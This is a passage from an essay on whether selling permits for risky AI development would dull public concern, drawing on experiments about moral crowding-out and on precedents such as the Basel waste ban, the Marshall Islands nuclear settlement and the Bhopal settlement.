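Taking money to live with a danger is different from watching a company pay to create one. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) describes a survey that Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee carried out in 1993 in central Switzerland, where the authorities were considering a site for nuclear waste. Of the people surveyed, 51 percent said they would accept the dump in their own community. The researchers then asked the same people to suppose that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, which ranged from about $2,000 to $6,500 across versions of the question. Acceptance fell to 25 percent. When the researchers raised the offer, only one of the people who had refused changed their mind.

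Economists call this *crowding out*, the weakening of a moral or civic motive by offering money. Many residents seem to have thought of the dump as a burden that some Swiss community had to bear, and the offer made accepting it a transaction rather than a duty. Sandel reports in his 2012 book that 83 percent of those who turned down the money said they could not be bribed. People who resent a bribe have not stopped minding the danger, and if the payment had made nuclear waste seem harmless, acceptance should have risen.

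The Swiss survey is therefore weak evidence that a price reduces stigma. It supports Sandel's broader point that money can drive out a sense of shared sacrifice, and it suggests that voters might resist paid exposure more than their government expected. Even the smallest Swiss offer, about twenty times the $100 per citizen in the AI example, reduced support.

An AI sale may not lose support in the same way. Switzerland's reactors had already produced waste that had to go somewhere. A country without an AI industry has no comparable duty to let a foreign company create a risk of extinction. If hardly anyone would agree to grant the permits for free, there is little civic willingness for a payment to crowd out, so the payment could only win people over. The Swiss pattern is more likely if the government first presents the AI work as a common project, such as a defense against pandemics, and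 then brings up dividends.

Opinions can also change after a policy begins. Heutel and Kelleher cite research finding that public support for a garbage tax rose after the tax passed. A survey taken before the first sale of AI permits might therefore overstate how much people would resist later sales.

### Late parents and carbon shoppers

The best-known evidence that payment changes people's own conduct comes from ten day-care centers in Haifa. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini report that six of them began charging parents 10 shekels, then about $3, for coming more than ten minutes late. Late pickups there roughly doubled, and they stayed about as frequent after the centers dropped the charge some weeks later. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting came to see the extra time as something they could buy.

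Later attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. In one, researchers asked people online to imagine how late they would be and got the opposite result. Kim puts limited weight on this because the participants were predicting their behavior and had no child to collect. In a laboratory version, fines reduced effort among participants who cared about others, which partly supports the original finding.

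In a real case from San Diego, by contrast, a price did not obviously make people more selfish. In 1996 the city began letting solo drivers pay to use lanes previously reserved for carpools. Before the change, about 15 percent of the lanes' users were driving alone illegally. Afterwards, only about 3 percent drove alone without paying, and carpooling increased. But Kim points out that paying a $2 fee was much more sensible than risking a fine of over $200, and that stricter enforcement may have helped.

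Experiments on carbon taxes are closer to the question of permits. In *Carbon Taxes Crowd Out Climate Concern*, Pizzo, Gravert and colleagues (2024) report a large randomized trial of online consumer choices. Higher taxes generally reduced demand for goods with high emissions. When the researchers announced a carbon tax but set it at zero, people chose fewer of these goods than under an import tax, perhaps because the name reminded them of the climate. Once people had to pay, demand was relatively higher under the carbon tax than under the import tax. This reversal came entirely from people who were concerned about the climate, who had a moral reason to hold back and so could lose it.

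How the government spends the money may also matter. *The Behavioral Effects of Carbon Taxes* (Grieder, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2022) reports laboratory evidence that carbon taxes can become less effective when people know that the revenue will go to environmental causes, although voters like that arrangement. Similarly, if a government promised to spend its permit revenue on AI safety research, the promise might make the sale popular at home but let the buyer feel that it had already done its part for safety.

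Fines do not always weaken good motives. Juan Camilo Cardenas and his colleagues had villagers in rural Colombia play a game for real money in which each player gained by collecting more firewood, but everyone lost if the group collected too much. In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (2000), they report that a weakly enforced outside rule made players more selfish, and that groups did better when they could talk to each other instead. Heutel and Kelleher compare this with a later study in which Cardenas found that a small fine could strengthen people's concern for others, and that the size of the fine made little difference. A small fine may sometimes remind people what the group expects.

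### Killing a mouse for ten euros

The studies so far concern prices and fines. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested whether trading itself makes people more willing to harm a third party. They offered participants in Germany €10 to let a healthy young mouse die. The mice were surplus laboratory animals, and the researchers looked after the ones that participants saved. Of the people who decided alone, 46 percent took the money. Among sellers who had to agree on a price with a buyer, 72 percent were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less. In a market with several buyers and sellers, the figure was 76 percent.

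Like a government selling AI permits, a seller in that market takes money for a harm that falls mainly on others. Both might also tell themselves that someone else will sell if they refuse.

But the comparison was flawed because the traders went through several rounds, while the people who decided alone did so only once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir gave people outside the market the same chance to decide repeatedly. Those people also became more willing to do harm, and the market no longer made a clear difference. The decline seems to have come from repeating the choice.

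For AI permits, this shifts the concern from payment to repetition. Yearly sales let citizens refuse the next one, but they also have the finance ministry make the same decision every year. By the tenth year, the ministry might treat issuing permits as routine, whether it sold them or gave them away.

Christoph Huber and colleagues (2023) showed how much a result of this kind can depend on the study's design. For *Competition and Moral Behavior*, they invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave worse. They chose 45 of the 95 designs at random and ran them online with 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behavior slightly worse, but the true effect varied a good deal between designs, so any one of the 45 experiments could have given a misleading answer. Kim's study, the Swiss survey and the day-care study each used a single setting,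 so the same caution applies to them.

### Why the findings can all be true

The same woman could despise a company that pays to pollute, turn down money to live near nuclear waste, and leave her son at day care an extra half hour because she is paying for it. She loses nothing by condemning the company. To accept the money for living near the waste, she would have to put a price on her family's safety, so she may find the offer insulting. The day-care charge relieves her of guilt about being late, which gives her a reason to believe that paying makes it all right.

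Kim's experiment is therefore good evidence against the claim that onlookers quickly stop condemning a harm once it has a price. It does not show that the people who pay keep their own scruples, and the evidence from carbon taxes suggests that some do not. These experiments also cannot refute the objection that selling a chance of human extinction is wrong even if everyone continues to mind it. Kim says she did not test that kind of objection.

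In an AI sale, people abroad who receive no money are the closest match to Kim's participants. They would probably still blame the buyer, and might blame it more than a company that got the same permits free. The buyer is more like the parents who arrived late. An engineer who hesitates to run a dangerous test because it might hurt people could hesitate less if her company had paid billions of dollars for permission. This is only a guess, because the experiments tested individuals spending small sums, while a company has lawyers, investors and a board.

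None of the experiments closely matches the situation of the selling country's citizens. Kim deliberately left out what the government did with its revenue, so her participants got nothing from the pollution they judged. A citizen who receives $100 a year has a small personal reason to think that the assessors have the danger under control, and a citizen whose clinic depends on the money has a much larger reason to think so.

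A price could cause this kind of complacency even about extinction, if the chance of it is small. Kim chose a mild pollutant because opinions about it could move in either direction. She told Krawiec in *Paying To Pollute with Hajin Kim* that if a pollutant killed everyone on contact, people would score it 100 out of 100 for immorality under any rule, so a price could not change the result. But the permits in the worked example carry only a 2 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. People who give mass murder a score of 100 might give that risk a 30 or an 80, so a price would have plenty of room to change how serious they think it is.

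### How to test the AI case

Researchers could test this by adapting Kim's experiment and running it in countries likely to sell. Participants would read that their country had permits it could not use itself, and that the permits carried a 2 in 100,000 risk of human extinction. The researchers would then assign each person at random to one of four accounts of what the government did:

| The government's decision | What citizens receive |
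|---|---|
| Retires the permits | Nothing |
| Gives them to a foreign company | Nothing |
| Sells them to the company for the treasury | No direct payment |
| Sells them to the company and shares out the money | $100 each |

If people minded the risk less when the government sold the permits than when it gave them away, the price would be the likely cause, since the company and the danger would be the same in both cases. If they minded it even less when they received a dividend, that would suggest that personal gain was affecting their judgement. The group whose government retired the permits would show how people saw the danger when nobody created it.

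The survey should ask separately, as earlier studies did, how wrong the company's work was, how wrong the government had been, how much the risk worries participants, and whether they would vote for the decision. Someone who hears about the dividend might vote against it as a bribe and still worry less about the risk. The researchers could also pay each participant $10 and let them donate some of it to a group campaigning for a lower cap, because giving up money is better evidence of concern than a survey score.

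With answers as spread out as Kim's, the researchers would need about 2,900 people in each group, or about 11,600 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference. They should question everyone before as well as after, because the average could stay the same even if the sale divided the country. This would happen if the dividend reassured half the participants by 10 points and outraged the other half by 10.

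Rather than rely on a single exposure, the researchers could send participants news of another permit transfer every month for a year. Transfers would be equally frequent whether the government sold the permits or gave them away. If concern declined at the same rate in both cases, repetition would be the likely cause, as it was with the mice. If concern declined faster after sales, the critics would have the evidence that Kim's study could not provide.

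A smaller version should put the same questions to legislators and finance officials, since they would do the selling. When a student in Krawiec's class asked on the podcast how regulators might react, Kim said it could go either way. Officials might trust other officials and so take the choice of a market as a sign that the danger was modest. Or they might know that the market was simply what they could get through parliament, and conclude nothing about the danger.

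## What governments have already taken money for

Researchers can only ask officials about an imaginary sale, but governments have made real decisions that come close to one. Some have considered taking money to let foreign companies bury toxic waste near their people. Others have taken money to settle their citizens' claims for past injuries. Selling AI permits would be more like accepting the waste, which a government can refuse before anyone is harmed. Refusing a settlement doesn't undo the injuries, but the settlements are still relevant because they show what can happen when a government sets a single price for a whole population's injuries.

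### Fifteen million tons of waste

In 1988 Guinea-Bissau, a West African country of about a million people, considered importing industrial waste. *Hazardous Waste Exports* (Handley, 1989) describes a contract with Lindaco, a Detroit company, to take three million metric tons a year of toxic by-products from tanneries and drug factories. *Dumping on Africa* (Christian Science Monitor, July 1988) gives the price as $40 a ton. That comes to $120 million a year, or about $120 per inhabitant, slightly more than the $100 per citizen in the AI example.

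Handley says that one year's payment exceeded the country's gross national product. Lipman's *A Dirty Dilemma* (2002) puts the total, $600 million over five years, at four times the national product, which would make each year's payment about 80 percent of it.

The price was still poor. Lipman cites disposal costs of $100 to $2,000 a ton in rich countries in 1988, so Guinea-Bissau would have received between 2 and 40 percent of what the waste's owners would have paid at home, not counting shipping costs.

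The danger would have fallen mostly on people near the coast, while people inland could have shared the income at much less risk. ICSF's *World News*, a newsletter for fishworkers, reports that the company planned to dump the waste where the soil was very absorbent, in a country whose tides regularly flood nearly a third of the land. *The Basel Convention* (Kilcoyne 1992) says the waste included methyl isocyanate, the gas that had killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India.

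Guinea-Bissau withdrew, but accounts differ on how far the deal had gone and what ended it. Handley and Kilcoyne describe an agreement, while Lipman says public concern inside the country kept the parties from concluding one. Kilcoyne and Noyes credit pressure from neighboring states, and Noyes adds that the government pulled out "regretfully". Montgomery, in *Sustainable Development or Environmental Imperialism?*, emphasizes political pressure from overseas and says that nobody had determined that the risks outweighed the benefits. The episode is good evidence that a poor government may be tempted to sell its people's exposure, but it does not show that the government thought the deal was bad.

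Scandals elsewhere in the region made the offer harder to defend. The Los Angeles Times' *West’s Waste Dumping Stirs Africa Controversy* reports that authorities in the Republic of the Congo arrested three senior officials and two other people over a plan to import a million tons of waste. Each stood to make $4 million. In Nigeria, an Italian businessman brought in about 4,000 tons under false labels, and the drums leaked in a backyard in the port of Koko. The Congolese plan would have failed Wenar's test, since citizens could not stop a sale they did not know about. In Koko, even the government had not agreed, because the importer had lied about what was in the drums. A public register of AI permits would make a secret sale much harder, though it would not stop a minister from taking a bribe to accept a low price.

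### From consent to a ban

Oumarou Youssoufou, who represented the Organisation of African Unity at the United Nations, told the Christian Science Monitor that unscrupulous businessmen had "taken advantage of our ignorance". Governments could answer that complaint by making exporters explain what they were sending or by stopping the exports.

Governments adopted the Basel Convention in 1989. Under it, an exporter may not ship hazardous waste until the receiving country, and any country on the route, has consented in writing. The exporting government must also stop a shipment if it has reason to believe that the recipient will not manage the waste safely. If it had no such reason, the receiving government's informed consent was at first enough.

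Many governments had wanted an outright ban, and there were already reasons to doubt that notices would keep anyone well informed. American law had required notice and consent since the mid-1980s. Handley reports that when an exporter sent 120 drums of chemical catalyst containing mercury sludge to South Africa, what would happen to them was described as "recycling". He also doubted that a receiving country could give truly informed consent if it lacked the scientists and institutions to judge what it was agreeing to.

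In 1994 the parties to the Basel Convention decided to ban exports of hazardous waste from rich countries to poorer ones, and in 1995 they adopted the ban as an amendment. It came into force 24 years later, on 5 December 2019. Lipman counted only 26 ratifications by August 2001, and Basel Action Network's *Ban Amendment* describes a long dispute over how many were needed.

The amendment reproduced in the UK government's *Amendment to the Basel Convention* (2024) requires Liechtenstein and members of the European Community and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to prohibit exports of hazardous waste to all other countries. The ban covers waste for final disposal and much of the waste meant for recycling. It makes no exception for a government that wants the waste, so a French company could not lawfully ship it to Guinea-Bissau today even if a minister there signed a consent form.

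The amendment is the closest international law has come to withdrawing a state's power to sell its people's exposure. It binds the exporters, which takes away many of the importing state's customers without declaring that state's consent void. According to the convention secretariat's *Questions and Answers*, it binds only the countries that have accepted it. Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* (2019) lists the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia among those that had not done so as of September 2019. An AI treaty could similarly forbid companies to buy permits from certain countries, but if the United States and China stayed out, nearly all of the buyers would be exempt.

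The ban still lets rich countries send hazardous waste to one another under the older rules, so it does not treat exposure as something that no state may ever sell. A clause that the amendment added to the preamble gives the reason for singling out poorer countries. It recognizes "a high risk" that exported waste, especially waste sent to developing countries, will not be managed soundly, according to the text on InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties.

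This reason applies poorly to AI permits, because the buyer would do the dangerous work and the seller would have nothing to manage. Handley's doubt about informed consent applies much better. A ministry that accepts a drum of sludge knows where it is, even if it cannot test the contents, but one selling AI permits would have to judge experiments in a foreign laboratory that its officials might never enter.

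### Whether the ban was paternalistic

Lipman supports the ban but takes the case against it seriously. She writes that rich countries appear paternalistic, and infringe poor countries' sovereign right to consent, when they impose a ban that those countries oppose. The ban could also eliminate thousands of jobs. One smelter in the Philippines produced 80 percent of the country's refined lead, and a United Nations study found that it might have to close if it could no longer get enough old batteries. Montgomery's account of Guinea-Bissau raises the same concern. The foreigners who objected to the deal may have been right about the danger, but stopping the deal did not reduce the country's debt.

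Lipman describes developing countries as the ban's chief initiators, which weakens the charge. More than 100 of them had already imposed national or regional bans of their own, but a country can struggle to enforce such a ban alone. The *Khian Sea*, a ship carrying incinerator ash from Philadelphia, spent 18 months going from port to port, and its crew left thousands of tons on a beach in Haiti. A government that has banned waste imports but has few inspectors may reasonably want the exporting country to stop such ships before they leave.

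This answers the charge for the countries that asked for the ban, but not for those that wanted to keep importing. A European exporter must obey the ban even when the receiving country has never accepted it.

Even people who agree willingly may be vulnerable in Satz's sense. Lipman describes a plant in South Africa where the British company Thor Chemicals reprocessed imported mercury waste. Workers stayed because unemployment was high and Thor "paid the highest wages". By 1992 two workers had died of mercury poisoning, and tests showed that almost 30 percent were at risk of severe poisoning. Besides the ban, Lipman wants rich countries to pay for alternatives, much as Satz suggests.

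A ban is paternalistic if it restricts people for their own good. This objection is much weaker against a ban on selling AI permits than against a ban on importing toxic waste. Guinea-Bissau could say that burying waste on its own coast was largely its own business, as long as the poison stayed there. But nearly all the expected deaths from an AI sale would be among foreigners, so foreigners who objected would be protecting themselves.

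### The Marshall Islands settlement

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, a group of Pacific atolls. It moved the people of Bikini and Enewetak off their land for the tests, and in 1954 fallout from its largest bomb reached people living on Rongelap and Utrik. For most of this period the United States also governed the islands as a trustee under an agreement with the United Nations.

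In June 1983 the governments of the United States and the Marshall Islands signed the Section 177 Agreement, which settled the islanders' claims. It took effect in 1986 with the Compact of Free Association, the treaty that ended American rule. About 58 percent of voters had approved the Compact in a plebiscite in September 1983. But they were making a deal with the country that still governed them, and because the settlement was part of the Compact, islanders who wanted self-government and thought the compensation too low had to accept both or reject both.

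The United States paid $150 million into a fund. The agreement called for the fund to earn $18 million a year, and the payments it scheduled for the first 15 years add up to exactly that:

| Recipient or purpose | Total over 15 years |
|---|---|
| People of Bikini | $75 million |
| People of Enewetak | $48.75 million |
| People of Rongelap | $37.5 million |
| People of Utrik | $22.5 million |
| Health care and radiation monitoring | $33 million |
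| Awards by a claims tribunal | $45.75 million |
| Running the tribunal | $7.5 million |
| Total | $270 million |

The $150 million fund had to return 12 percent a year to earn $18 million. If it earned less, the managers had to make up the difference from the principal. Even with a steady return of 8 percent, the fund would have run out in the fifteenth year.

In exchange, the Marshall Islands gave up all claims, "past, present and future", by its government and its citizens, and American courts could no longer hear them. If islanders brought claims anyway, their government had to cover the cost to the United States, up to $150 million. It could take this money from the fund, so one islander's successful lawsuit might have used up money meant for other islanders.

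The agreement created the Nuclear Claims Tribunal, which could rule on every claim but could not order the United States to pay. Over the next two decades, the tribunal awarded about $2.3 billion, mostly for damage to the four atolls. This was about fifteen times the original fund, and most of it remains unpaid. The comparison may overstate how far the settlement fell short, because the United States was not a party before the tribunal and later disputed its methods. But even half that amount would have been more than seven times the fund.

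The agreement let the Marshall Islands ask Congress for more money if new injuries came to light that nobody could reasonably have identified in 1986, and if those injuries made the terms "manifestly inadequate". Congress did not have to provide any. The islands' government made such a request in 2000, the Bush administration advised against it, and Congress did not pay the outstanding awards. The people of Bikini and Enewetak sued, but lower courts dismissed their cases, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear them.

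The United States has not changed its position since. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Formalizes Agreements With the Marshall Islands* (2023) reports that the American negotiator, Joseph Yun, told Congress, "We completely believe Section 177 remains in effect". In March 2024, Congress approved a renewed Compact that included further aid for the islands but left the settlement in force.

The tests were over when the two governments signed, but much of the harm was still to come. A woman who learned in 2005 that the fallout had given her cancer had lost her claim against the United States in 1986. People might also return to contaminated land, and the agreement made the Marshall Islands responsible for controlling how that land was used. To that extent, the Marshallese government had taken money for a future danger as well as for past injuries.

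This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants to set a price for AI risk in advance. In the worked example, each citizen would want $20 for the added exposure. If $20 were too low by the same factor as the fund, the right amount would be $300, three times the $100 dividend.

### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal owned by an Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American chemical company. The gas killed more than 3,000 people, according to InforMEA. When India sued Union Carbide in Bhopal in 1986, it counted more than 500,000 people seeking damages and said nobody had yet established the full extent of the injuries, according to LegitQuest's *Union Carbide Corporation v. Union Of India*.

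Most of the victims were poor and had little chance against a multinational company. In 1985 the Indian parliament gave the central government the exclusive right to act for them. Lawyers call this kind of authority *parens patriae*, a state's power to protect people who cannot protect themselves.

India first sued in New York, where private lawyers for the victims had negotiated a settlement of about $350 million and asked for a hearing on whether it was fair. Judge John Keenan refused. According to the text of the case on CaseMine, he did so at the request of India, which considered the amount too small. He sent the dispute to the Indian courts. In February 1989 India, which had been seeking more than $3 billion, settled for $470 million, also without giving the victims a hearing. That was about $940 for each of the 500,000 people who had sought damages by 1986. At 10 percent interest,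 the $350 million would have grown to about $460 million by the time of the 1989 settlement, so the extra three years gained the victims very little.

India's Supreme Court had approved the settlement, and in May 1989 it explained its reasons in *Union Carbide Corporation vs. Union of India*. It felt a compelling duty to get immediate relief to people who had already waited more than four years. The victims then challenged the law under which the government had settled for them, and the court upheld it that December in *Charan Lal Sahu vs. Union of India* (1989, reported in 1990).

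The court held that the state could take over the claims because the victims could not pursue them effectively alone. But the 1985 law required the government to consider the victims' wishes and let their lawyers take part, and the court concluded that the victims should have had notice of the settlement and a chance to comment before it was final. It still refused to undo the deal. The chief justice, borrowing from Shakespeare, wrote that a little wrong is sometimes permissible for the sake of a great right. New hearings would delay the money, and the victims could still raise their objections when the court reviewed the settlement.

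The victims also complained of a conflict of interest, because public financial institutions owned about a fifth of the Indian subsidiary. The court answered that no one else could represent so many people. A government selling AI permits could not make the same excuse. It would also have a conflict of interest, as the trustee view implies, but half a million injured people would not be waiting for the money from that deal, so holding hearings first would only delay the sale.

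In its review, *Union Carbide Corporation vs. Union of India* (1991), the Supreme Court again let the settlement stand, although it contained no clause for reopening it if the injuries proved worse than expected. The judges revived the criminal charges that the settlement had ended, and ruled that the Indian government would have to make up the difference if the money ran out. That was a sensible way to protect the victims, since the government had agreed to the amount. But it also meant that Indian taxpayers, including some of the victims, would cover any shortfall in compensation for an American company's accident.

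In 2010 the government asked the court to make Union Carbide's successors pay more than 70 billion rupees on top of the 1989 settlement of about 7 billion rupees. It argued that the settlement was based on far too few deaths and injuries. Five judges rejected the request in March 2023. They said the government itself was responsible for covering any shortfall, and criticized it for never buying the insurance that the court had ordered in 1991 for people whose symptoms might appear later.

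### What the precedents are worth to a seller

The settlements show that the law sometimes lets governments settle their citizens' claims without asking each of them, and a defender of the AI sale could cite them for that. But a lawyer with authority to settle a client's injury claim has no authority to let someone injure the client again. India took over existing claims and settled them for money. It did not claim that it could have accepted $470 million in 1983 to let the gas escape, or even to let Union Carbide run a plant with a known chance of a leak.

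A careful buyer would probably also ask for protection from lawsuits, which would make the settlements more relevant. Suppose the contract for the permits contained the terms that the United States obtained from the Marshall Islands, and an AI disaster then killed 100,000 people in the selling country. The survivors could not sue the company in its home courts, and if they won damages elsewhere, their government might have to repay the company out of the money from the permits. A treaty could rule out such terms, or at least let an independent court decide when to reopen the price, since leaving that decision to the party that would have to pay did not work for the Marshall Islands.

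The waste trade gives critics of the sale better support. Governments at first allowed waste exports to poor states that gave informed consent, but many later decided that consent was not enough. The comparison is imperfect, because part of their reason was that poor countries could not handle the waste, and some importing countries never agreed with them. Still, it shows that international law can restrict such sales without first settling whether a people's safety is inalienable. The ban took effect 31 years after the offer to Guinea-Bissau, and if a treaty allowed the wrong kind of AI sale, governments might not have that long to correct it.

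In all three cases, some people were not exposed to the danger. The waste would have left Detroit, the United States held its largest tests thousands of miles from its own cities, and Union Carbide's shareholders did not live beside the plant. This is much of why the deals look exploitative, and it would not be true of an extinction.

But people outside the danger also provided what remedies there were. Italy took back the waste from Koko, which Kilcoyne says cost more than $15 million. American taxpayers financed the Marshall Islands fund, and judges in Delhi were still hearing arguments about Bhopal 38 years after the leak. These remedies were late and often inadequate, and they depended on countries and courts that had survived intact. They are a useful guide to what citizens might recover after an AI disaster that spared part of the world, but not after one that caused human extinction.
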